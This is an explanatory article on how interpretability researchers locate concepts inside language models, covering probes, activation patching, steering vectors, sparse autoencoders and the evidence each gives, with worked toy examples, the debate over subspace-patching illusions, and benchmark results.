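# Why researchers locate concepts inside neural networks, and how well the uses hold up

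## What it means to locate a concept in a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers set by training rather than rules written by a programmer. Nobody decides where in those numbers a language model will store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, or the difference between a polite request and a rude one. Much of the work in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, consists of locating concepts. Researchers look for the part of a network from which they can read a given concept, or the part that makes the network's behaviour depend on it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call localisation a basic goal of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations.

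*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering from concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers take a network apart and then ask what each piece does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a human concept and look for the pieces that correspond to it. Locating a concept is mostly concept-based work, though researchers who reverse engineer a network also end up making claims about where things are.

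### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every large language model is a transformer. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors, one per token, start the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and is just the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, and in large models the stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions.

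A layer contains two sorts of parts. Attention heads move information from one token to another. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head working at "in" can fetch what earlier layers have added to the stream at "Tower". The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward network") handles each token on its own. It multiplies the stream vector x by one matrix, puts every resulting number through a simple nonlinear function g, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector that it adds back:

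MLP(x) = g(x·W_in)·W_out

The neurons are the numbers in the middle, g(x·W_in). In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use "neuron" only for these numbers and call the entries of any other vector "units" or "dimensions", which helps avoid confusion. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into the scores for the next token.

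An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. If the stream has d dimensions, the MLP's two matrices hold a total of 8d² numbers, and the attention matrices of the same layer hold 4d². This matches the rule of thumb in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers new to the subject, that about two thirds of a model's parameters are in the MLPs. The four-to-one ratio also means that neurons have to share the stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results.

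Researchers can look for a concept in a network's parameters or in its activations, and the two searches may give different answers. Parameters, or weights, are the entries of the network's matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, including the stream vectors, the neuron values and the outputs of the heads. A change to the parameters lasts and can affect how the network processes every later input, whereas a change to the activations lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it.

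The stream's coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore usually look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of activations along which a concept may vary, rather than asking what the 17th entry of the stream means. Neurons are a more natural place to look for single meanings, because the function g acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would break that.

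### What researchers mean by a concept

A concept, in this literature, is whatever a researcher looks for in a network under a human-readable name: a fact, a topic, a personality trait, or the belief that a test is under way. This is a loose standard. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, the philosopher Räz (2023) adopts an equally loose theory, on which having a concept requires certain abilities but not consciousness. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes what follows from it (a cat is an animal, and usually has fur). A set of labelled examples provides only a sample of the extension.

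This causes a difficulty because nearly all the methods below use examples to pick out a concept. Räz discusses an image classifier that learned to distinguish airfields and hangars from other scenes. Earlier researchers reported that it contained an airplane detector, but the network may have been responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. More varied examples reduce this ambiguity but don't remove it. Strictly, a researcher locates whatever separates one set of examples from another, and the name given to it is an interpretation. For example, if every deceptive answer in a dataset is longer than every honest one, a researcher who reports finding deception may have found length instead.

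It is also unclear what the network's own units of meaning are, if it has any. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call these units "features" in *Toy Models of Superposition* and consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which lets in arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which leaves out anything a network has discovered and people have not. They use the third, which counts a property as a feature if a large enough network would reliably set aside a neuron for it, and they admit that this is slightly circular.

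### How the basic methods work

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept from activations. The researcher runs the model on inputs with and without the concept, records the activations at a chosen place (say, the stream at the last token after layer 20), and fits a classifier to tell the two groups of recordings apart, leaving the model unchanged. Most probes are linear. They compute w·z + b, where z is the recorded vector, and classify the concept as present when the result is above zero, so the weights w define a direction. Repeating this at every layer shows where the concept is easiest to read. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) describe a similar method from image recognition, in which a linear classifier separates pictures of stripes from other pictures. Researchers can then use the resulting direction to check how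 much a push towards "stripes" raises the score for "zebra". Without a test like this, a probe shows only that the information is present. The network may not use it, and Lee and colleagues warn that the probe may have found a mere correlation.

Activation patching tests for use, by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda set it out as three runs. In the clean run the model gets "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved Eiffel Tower value. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer. A common way to put a number on this uses the logit difference, the raw score for "Paris" minus the raw score for "Rome", and asks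 how much of the gap the patch restores. Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run; then the patch has restored (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or half. The choice of prompts decides what the test finds. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces the landmark, while swapping the English prompt for an Italian one traces the language. (Causal tracing, an early version that corrupts the prompt with random noise, belongs to the story of rewriting facts.)

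A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept while the model runs, without changing its parameters. To build one, they record activations at one layer for prompts that show the concept and prompts that do not, then subtract the second average from the first. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) writes this as v = mean(b) − mean(a), where b is the activations with the concept and a is those without it. The update is x ← x + αv, where α sets the strength. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists several methods, including Activation Addition, which uses a single pair of prompts and adds the difference at one token, and Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages over many pairs and adds the result at every token of the reply. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) built vectors for 500 concepts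 in Google's open model Gemma3-27B. For each, it recorded the activation for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept word, and subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns. Each vector had 5,376 numbers, and most experiments added it at layer 37 with α set to 4. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the same vector can have different effects in different contexts, because later layers process the changed activations.

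Superposition is the hypothesis that networks hold more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. It would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere with each other. In a regular pentagon, a feature that is fully on also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbouring direction and −0.81 on each of the two far ones. A nonlinearity that cuts off negative values removes the −0.81, but the 0.31 remains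 as noise. Rare features are seldom active together, so the benefit of representing more of them outweighs the interference. Large networks also have room for many features, since the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of their results would carry over to large models.

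A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a second network, which researchers train on activations recorded at one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths a, and its decoder rebuilds x as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|a_j|

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The left-hand term grows when the rebuilding is poor and the right-hand term grows when many features are active, so for any one input most strengths end up at zero. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the usual length of the list as 16 to 128 times the model's dimension, which for a stream of 5,376 dimensions comes to between 86,000 and 688,000 features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, or at the words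 it makes more likely. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples to begin with; the naming comes afterwards. Zhang and colleagues list its troubles too: some features never activate, broad features can crowd out specific ones, and small errors in the rebuilt activations can add up until they no longer behave like the originals.

### Three kinds of location

"The concept is at layer 20" can mean at least three things, which call for different evidence.

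A representational location is a place in the network from which someone can read the concept. The evidence for one is that a probe or other readout, using only information from that place, gets new examples right more often than suitable controls do. Other places may carry the same information, and in a transformer they often will, because the residual stream passes it from layer to layer. To show that the concept is mainly in one place, researchers have to show that a readout from that place does better than one from the rest of the network, or from other places of the same size.

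A concept's causal location is a place in the network where an intervention changes the behaviour that depends on the concept. An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or parameters, made to see how it affects the output; for causal location, the usual targets are activations. The behaviour must change in the expected way while the model otherwise keeps working, since enough damage almost anywhere will alter the output. The claim should also specify whether the location is necessary or sufficient for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show why this matters with two hypothetical circuits. In the first, the output needs both components A and B. Breaking either one destroys the behaviour, but restoring only A in a corrupted run does not bring it back, because B is still corrupted. In the second, either A or B is enough. Restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one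 has no effect, because the other still produces the behaviour. Similar redundancy occurs in real models, where researchers have found attention heads that become active only after someone disables the heads that normally perform the task.

An editable location is a set of parameters that can be changed to alter a concept's effect on behaviour without affecting other behaviour. Researchers test for one by editing only those parameters and checking that the edit works on the target, still works when the question is rephrased, and leaves unrelated answers unchanged. A successful edit proves that changing these parameters is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the network stored the concept there. To claim that these parameters are the right place to edit, researchers also need to show that the same effort elsewhere would have worked less well.

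### A network with two neurons

A toy network has two neurons and one output. The neurons' activations are 3 and 1 when the concept is present, and 1 and 3 when it is absent. The output fires when neuron 1's activation exceeds 2. If the concept is present half the time, each neuron's average activation is 2.

| Situation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 3 | 1 | 2 | fires |
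| Concept absent | 1 | 3 | 2 | silent |
| Present, neuron 2 fixed at its mean | 3 | 2 | 2 | fires |
| Absent, neuron 2 fixed at its mean | 1 | 2 | 2 | silent |
| Present, neuron 1 fixed at its mean | 2 | 1 | 2 | silent |
| Present, threshold raised to 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | silent |

A probe that reads only neuron 2 is always right, because the neuron's value is below 2 when the concept is present and above 2 when it is absent. Neuron 2 is therefore a perfect representational location, but it is not a causal location, because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the output. Fixing it at 2, which Heimersheim and Nanda would call mean ablation, changes nothing in either case. Fixing neuron 1 at 2 stops the output, since 2 does not exceed the threshold of 2, so neuron 1 is necessary. Patching shows that neuron 1 is also sufficient. Copying its value from a "present" run into an "absent" run sets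 the neurons to (3, 3), and the output fires. Copying neuron 2's value instead sets them to (1, 1), and the output does not fire.

The last row shows an edit that raises the threshold, which is a parameter, from 2 to 4. This removes the behaviour without changing either neuron, so a researcher could still read the concept from the neurons exactly as well as before. Changing the weights into neuron 1 so that its value is always 1 would also remove the behaviour.

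This case can't show whether the edit leaves other behaviour alone, because the network has no other behaviour. If a second concept also drove neuron 1 to 3 and was supposed to make the output fire, the new threshold would stop it from doing so. If the second concept drove neuron 1 to 5 instead, the output would still fire. The same parameter could therefore be a poor editable location in one network and a good one in the other, even though nothing about the concept under study differs between them.

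### Which units, and how many

The answers in the table depend on describing the network neuron by neuron. The same network can also be described by the difference between the two neurons and their sum. The difference is +2 when the concept is present and −2 when it is absent, while the sum is always 4, so only the difference carries information about the concept. Fixing the difference at its mean of 0 makes both neurons read 2, and the output stops. In this description, the best place to read the concept is also the place that controls the behaviour, so the mismatch between reading and causing disappears even though the network has not changed.

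A claim about location therefore has to name its units: neurons, heads, layers, directions, SAE features, or blocks of parameters. "Not in any single neuron" is compatible with "in a single direction", and under superposition one would expect to see just that. (Whether neurons or learned features are the right units is a dispute about how to explain a network, and it is still going on.)

A claim about where a concept is located also has to include how many units are allowed. Saying that a concept is in two neurons is uninformative if the network has only two. The same problem is easier to miss in a large model, where a probe with access to a whole layer can use thousands of numbers. Its success gives little reason to think that the concept is in any particular part of that layer. The number of units also affects causal results. When Zhang and Nanda re-examined the recall of facts in GPT-2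 XL, an early OpenAI model, they followed the usual practice of restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They found that this produces a more pronounced peak than patching single layers and adding up the effects. A peak "at layer 16" in such a plot therefore shows the effect of restoring a group of five layers.

Counts of different units can't be compared directly. An SAE feature is a direction across the entire residual stream, so one feature isn't straightforwardly a smaller place than ten neurons. Others could check a more specific claim, such as that a linear probe using one direction in the residual stream after layer 20 separates the two groups in a given set of examples, and does so better than the same probe after layer 5.

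### The argument for looking

People say they locate concepts because knowing where a concept is lets them do some other task better. These tasks are rewriting a fact, removing knowledge, monitoring a model while it runs, steering and auditing it, explaining how it works, and learning something about the world from what the model has learned.

The baseline without location is the same task done without knowing where the concept is. A researcher can make the same kind of change at a random place, or at a default layer chosen without the concept in mind. A researcher can also ignore the internals and either write a better prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired behaviour and letting the training process determine which parameters change.

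Random baselines are easy to run and can be surprisingly strong. In the two-neuron network, the steering vector is (3, 1) − (1, 3) = (2, −2), and adding it when the concept is absent makes the output fire. But any vector that adds more than 1 to neuron 1 has the same effect, and nearly two in five random vectors of equal length do so. Such accidental matches are much rarer in high dimensions. In a stream of 5,376 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about a seventy-third of its length along any given direction. It can still disturb the model in other ways, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) includes random vectors of matched length as controls. Beating a random vector is still a weak test of usefulness, because a user who can get the same effect by asking for it in the prompt doesn't need even an accurate steering vector.

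So the premise about L can be true while the premise about the task is false. In the two-neuron network, a researcher can correctly identify neuron 1 and confirm it by patching, but this doesn't help them switch the behaviour off. Ordinary training on examples where the output should stay silent could raise the threshold without anyone knowing what neuron 1 does. Locating the concept does help with detecting it after that edit, because the output is now always silent but either neuron still indicates the concept.

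## How a claim about location is tested

Most claims that a concept is located somewhere in a network rest on the same argument. Researchers use a method to pick a place, usually one where a probe reads the concept well. They change the activations there, and when the model's behaviour changes as they expected, they conclude that the concept is there. That conclusion can be false even when both premises are true, and researchers have found examples in real models.

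### What a high probe score proves

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can score well by learning the task itself, even if the network hasn't learned it. For example, when the task is to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, many English words nearly always have the same label. A probe that can identify each word can memorise its usual label, whether or not the network represents grammar.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, in roughly the proportions of the real labels, and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Then they trained the same kind of probe to predict the random labels, which they call a control task. No network could have learned these labels, so any success at predicting them comes from the probe. They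 call the real accuracy minus the control accuracy the probe's selectivity. Their results for ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer, were as follows.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
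| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The large MLP gains a tenth of a point over the linear probe on the real labels and more than 21 points on the random ones, so it uses its extra power almost entirely to memorise. The last row matters most for questions of location. Probes read parts of speech more accurately from the first layer, but their selectivity is higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang explain that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

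*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks always give a word like "love" the same label, whereas in language it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best possible model for a control task therefore only memorises labels, which makes the task an odd substitute for language. The objection is fair, and it means a control task rules out only the shortcut it imitates, which here is memorisation.

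Researchers now design controls to test for the specific shortcuts they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

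*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Even if they do, the network may not use that information.

### Readable in one place, used in another

In the two-neuron network, a probe could read the concept perfectly from neuron 2, which had no effect on the output. Large models have places like this too. *Encoding Without Influence* (Sharma and Le, 2026) studied demographic information in language models. The researchers used SAE features to see where the models represented it, and patching, steering and ablation (switching parts off) to see where it affected behaviour. The representation was strong in early layers, but the measurable influence came mostly in later ones. This is a little surprising because the residual stream carries early information forward, but changing that information early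 may have little effect if other tokens or directions also carry it.

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* reports a more extreme case. A language model that sees a few worked examples in its prompt can usually tell which task they illustrate. In Llama-3.2-3B, probes identified the task with 100 per cent accuracy from the activations at single positions in the prompt. Yet replacing the activations at any one of those positions, in any of the model's 28 layers, with activations from a different task never made the model switch tasks. The paper concludes that the model spreads the task's identity over many positions. Heimersheim and Nanda's circuit, in which either of two components is enough, would produce the same pattern, because the unchanged component would still determine the output.

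Probes can also miss activations that affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects strongly influenced the count, but probes could read the count from them only weakly. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy would have led researchers to the final layer, where probes read the count accurately but changing the object activations had no effect on it.

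Finding where a model represents a concept leaves open whether the representation is accurate. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared the distances between demographic groups inside a language model with the distances between the same groups' answers in real surveys. The correlation reached 0.63 for political and socio-economic groups but was weak for combinations of race and religion. The clearest causal pathway was for a kind of identity that the model represented poorly, while the kind it represented best had no single-layer pathway that remained significant after statistical correction. However, replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2 per cent of its prediction error, so there was little behaviour for any internal location to explain.

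### Truthfulness in sixteen attention heads

These results are a good reason to test locations by intervening. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked how much a successful intervention proves about location. Their example was inference-time intervention, a method Li and colleagues developed to make a model's answers more truthful by steering a few attention heads.

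The model was Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on questions paired with true or false answers, and record the output of every head (128 numbers) at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and keep the 16 heads whose probes are most accurate.
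3. For each of those heads, subtract the average output for false answers from the average for true ones. This gives a direction u.
4. While the model writes its answer, add ασu to the head's output at every token, where σ is the standard deviation of the activations along u and α sets the strength.

A fine-tuned judge model rates the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main score multiplies the two, so a model can't do well by giving noncommittal answers.

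As a first control, Wang and Veitch drew 16 heads at random and computed steering vectors for them in the same way, repeating this 16 times. Steering the probed heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same statistics, so if the true and false answers barely differ at some head, the probe does badly and the steering vector is mostly noise. Steering at a random head might then fail because the head is the wrong place or because the edit was bad. To tell which, researchers need the best possible edit at each place.

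To find it, Wang and Veitch turned the search into a training problem. They paired true answers with false ones, which gave 6,560 training pairs, and used IPO, an objective for fine-tuning on preferences. IPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, up to a set margin. They let training change only the matrix W that carries the heads' outputs into the residual stream, and only by a rank-one update, which is about the simplest change one can make to a matrix. In each layer, the update adds this to the stream:

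(a·o) × Wb

Here o is the combined output of the layer's 32 heads, and training finds the vectors a and b. The vector b has a block of 128 numbers for each head, which serves as that head's steering vector. Setting the blocks for all other heads to zero confines the edit to the chosen heads. The number a·o sets the edit's strength and can vary from token to token, whereas the original method uses a fixed α.

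When every head was available, this training gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than the simple steering had. Wang and Veitch treated that as the best achievable result. The edit did about as well when they confined it to the 16 probed heads, but it often did just as well in the same random sets of heads that had failed before. Its success in the probed heads is therefore not strong evidence that truthfulness is located there.

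Sixteen heads may be so many that editing them can produce almost any behaviour. So Wang and Veitch tested 24 randomly chosen heads, editing one at a time. For five of them, the edit worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the 24 are typical, editing any one of about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work as well.

The single-head result needs careful interpretation because the restriction applies only to b, which determines what the edit writes. The edit's strength, a·o, still depends on the output of every head in the layer, so an edit that writes through one head can use information from all 32. Restricting a as well would show how many single heads still work without information from the others. This caveat doesn't strengthen the case for the 16 probed heads, because editing through the random sets was restricted in the same way.

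Probing still found better places to apply the simple steering vector, so someone who only wants an edit that takes little compute can use it to choose heads. The probed heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers and ignore what it would write. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with the model's knowledge than with its output, but add that their evidence for this is not rigorous. The edit also shows that changing those heads can change the model's truthfulness, though someone who monitored only those heads could miss a change made elsewhere.

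This is one concept in one fairly small model, and other concepts may turn out to have special places. The logical point needs only one example, however: a successful edit is compatible with a location that is no better than a random one, so success by itself can't tell the two apart. (Hase and colleagues had already found that the layers where facts appear to be are not reliably the best layers for editing them.)

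### A direction that works without being used

Researchers often patch only one direction within a component. One way to find such a direction is distributed alignment search (DAS), from Geiger and colleagues, which trains a direction until patching along it makes the model behave as if the concept had changed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can pass this test even though the network doesn't use it when running normally.

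Their example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. The output is always x. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The third determines the output. Suppose the network is running with x = 1, and a researcher patches in activations from a run with x = 5.

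| Direction patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row shows the illusion. Along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the two runs are at 1/√2 and 5/√2. The patch closes this gap by adding 4/√2 times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0). The gap comes entirely from the disconnected value, but the patch also adds 2 to the dormant value, and that changes the output to 5. The network never produces the patched state (3, 2, 1) on its own, because its second value is always zero.

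Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using the task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads and contributes almost nothing.

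DAS still found a direction in that MLP. Patching along it cut the logit difference between the two names by 46.7 per cent on average, whereas patching the whole MLP slightly increased the difference. To see why, Makelov and colleagues looked at which neuron activity could affect the MLP's output. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on what it writes. When they removed the part of the direction that lay in these disconnected dimensions and patched again, the cut fell to 13.5 per cent. Removing the disconnected part had much less effect on a direction that DAS found in the residual stream. Patching along that direction cut the difference by 140.7 per cent before the removal, meaning that the model now tended to favour the wrong name, and by 127.5 per cent afterwards.

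Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the inventors of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that good directions will usually have a disconnected part too, because training doesn't force activations to vary only in ways that later layers use. Their evidence is the third value in the toy network, which clearly carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8, well short of 5.

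The arithmetic is right for that vector, but Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction using a vector of length 1. Rescaled to that length, (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives the full 5. This still doesn't show that the test works, because in a network with one output, every direction that affects the output becomes the same vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5, once its disconnected part is removed and the rest is rescaled. The illusory direction therefore also gives 5. The toy network shows how the illusion can arise, but not whether the test detects it. Makelov and colleagues say in a footnote that the labels in their toy example are partly artificial, because rotating the hidden values would make the illusory direction the one that carries the signal.

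Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, against 74.8 per cent for the residual-stream direction, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. A large percentage cut in the logit difference can also be trivial: if the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the difference has halved but the probability has barely changed. In this experiment, though, the starting difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Cutting it by 46.7 per cent brings the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a real effect. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

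The reply is convincing for a second experiment, which used facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way may return only one particular answer, and would probably not work for any other fact.

The two groups largely agree about the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the name-position direction and found that patching it changed about 70 per cent of answers in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. They also found that no single head in layer 8 was enough, and that patching both of the heads earlier work had singled out changed less than 20 per cent. The groups disagree about whether finding a hidden pathway that only a patch activates reveals a fact about the network or misleads us about it. It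 misleads anyone who wants to know how the model normally does the task, and patching alone won't reveal the mistake.

An intervention can also work at a location the model does use and still mislead researchers about what that location represents. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* applied DAS to three language models that had to judge whether sums were correct. It found a subspace (a small set of directions) that could steer wrong judgements towards right ones and that looked like a representation of arithmetic truth. On new examples, a probe in this subspace for whether the sum was correct did no better than chance, while a probe for what the model was about to answer was always right. The subspace therefore held the model's verdict, which can be distinguished from the truth only on examples the model gets wrong.

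### Scoring the methods

Single experiments can mislead in many ways, so it helps to test the methods on problems with known answers. Chang, Thomason and Jia built two benchmarks for methods that look for memorised text. In INJ, the researchers write a piece of text into a small set of weights they have chosen, and a method scores well if it finds those weights. DEL uses text that the model memorised in ordinary training, where nobody knows the right answer, so the researchers switch off the neurons a method picks and check whether the model forgets the text. The two benchmarks mostly rank the methods in the same order, and methods adapted from pruning (cutting out parts that a network can do without) do well on both. But *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) notes, in describing these results, that removing the neurons often damages the model's memory of other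 texts as well, so many of the neurons these methods find are not specific to one text.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has a wider scope. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up two competitions, with four tasks and models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. One is for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. To score a circuit, they replace everything outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt and calculate

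f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference. If m is 4 for the whole model, −2 with everything replaced and 2.5 for the circuit, then f is 4.5/6, or 0.75. They repeat this for circuits of different sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections upwards, and measure how far f stays from 1 on the whole. Zero is perfect, and random circuits score around 0.7.

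The best method overall was a version of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what patching each connection would do. It scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the sentences about Mary and John, and 0.22 on hard science questions with Llama. Actually patching every connection takes much longer and did not reliably do better. On a small model that the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit, actual patching scored 0.28 at picking out the right connections, compared with 0.44 for random guessing and 0.81 for the best estimate. Mueller and colleagues ran actual patching on fewer examples, which may partly explain these results. They also note that it tests one connection at a time, which can be a poor guide to what several do together.

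The other competition is closer to locating a concept. Entrants propose a variable, such as whether an addition carries a one, and say where the model stores it. For example, a test might run the model on 17 + 25, which carries a one, but replace the value at the proposed location with the value from 30 + 47, which does not. If the proposal is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such predictions that are correct. The table gives the average score across all layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

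| Method | Position of the right option, Llama-3.1 | Carried one, Llama-3.1 | Carried one, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Selected dimensions of the vector | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

DAS did best in most cases, though not for the carrying variable in Gemma-2. SAE features did no better than the plain dimensions of the vector, a poor result given that researchers train SAEs to find more meaningful units. The comparison does favour DAS, because its direction is trained for the variable being tested, while SAE features are learned without reference to the task. The DAS scores also give a rough idea of how much the choice of layer matters. DAS trains a new direction at each layer, and the best layer beats the average by 14 points for the position of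 the right option.

The subspace illusion is a concern for any ranking that DAS wins. Outside the Mary and John task, the benchmark's own entries patch the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think illusions are less likely. The benchmark also scores each method on examples it did not train on, as Wu and colleagues recommend.

A shared task later in 2025 invited other teams to improve on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging several circuit-finding methods helped, as did discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Only one team entered methods for locating variables. Its two methods add nonlinear functions to DAS, and both raised the average score on Llama from 58 to 70 when the task was to change which country the model associates with a city.

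Arad and colleagues are cautious about this gain because recent work suggests that a flexible enough nonlinear method can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem in probes, and it calls for similar controls here. The simpler of the two new methods did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring. Neither competition tests whether knowing a location is useful for anything. AxBench, a benchmark for steering, comes closer to testing that.

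### What a sound claim reports

A reader who wants to check a claim about location needs at least the following:

- the examples that define the concept, including some on which it comes apart from its likeliest rivals, such as what is true and what the model is about to answer;
- the units, how many of them the method could use, and whether the claim is about reading, causing or editing;
- for a probe, its score on a control that imitates the most plausible shortcut;
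- for an intervention, how often the answer changed on new examples as well as how far the logits moved, and what happened to unrelated behaviour;
- the result of an equally well-optimised edit at random places of the same size;
- for a learned direction, whether it still works without its disconnected part, and other evidence that the model uses it in normal running.

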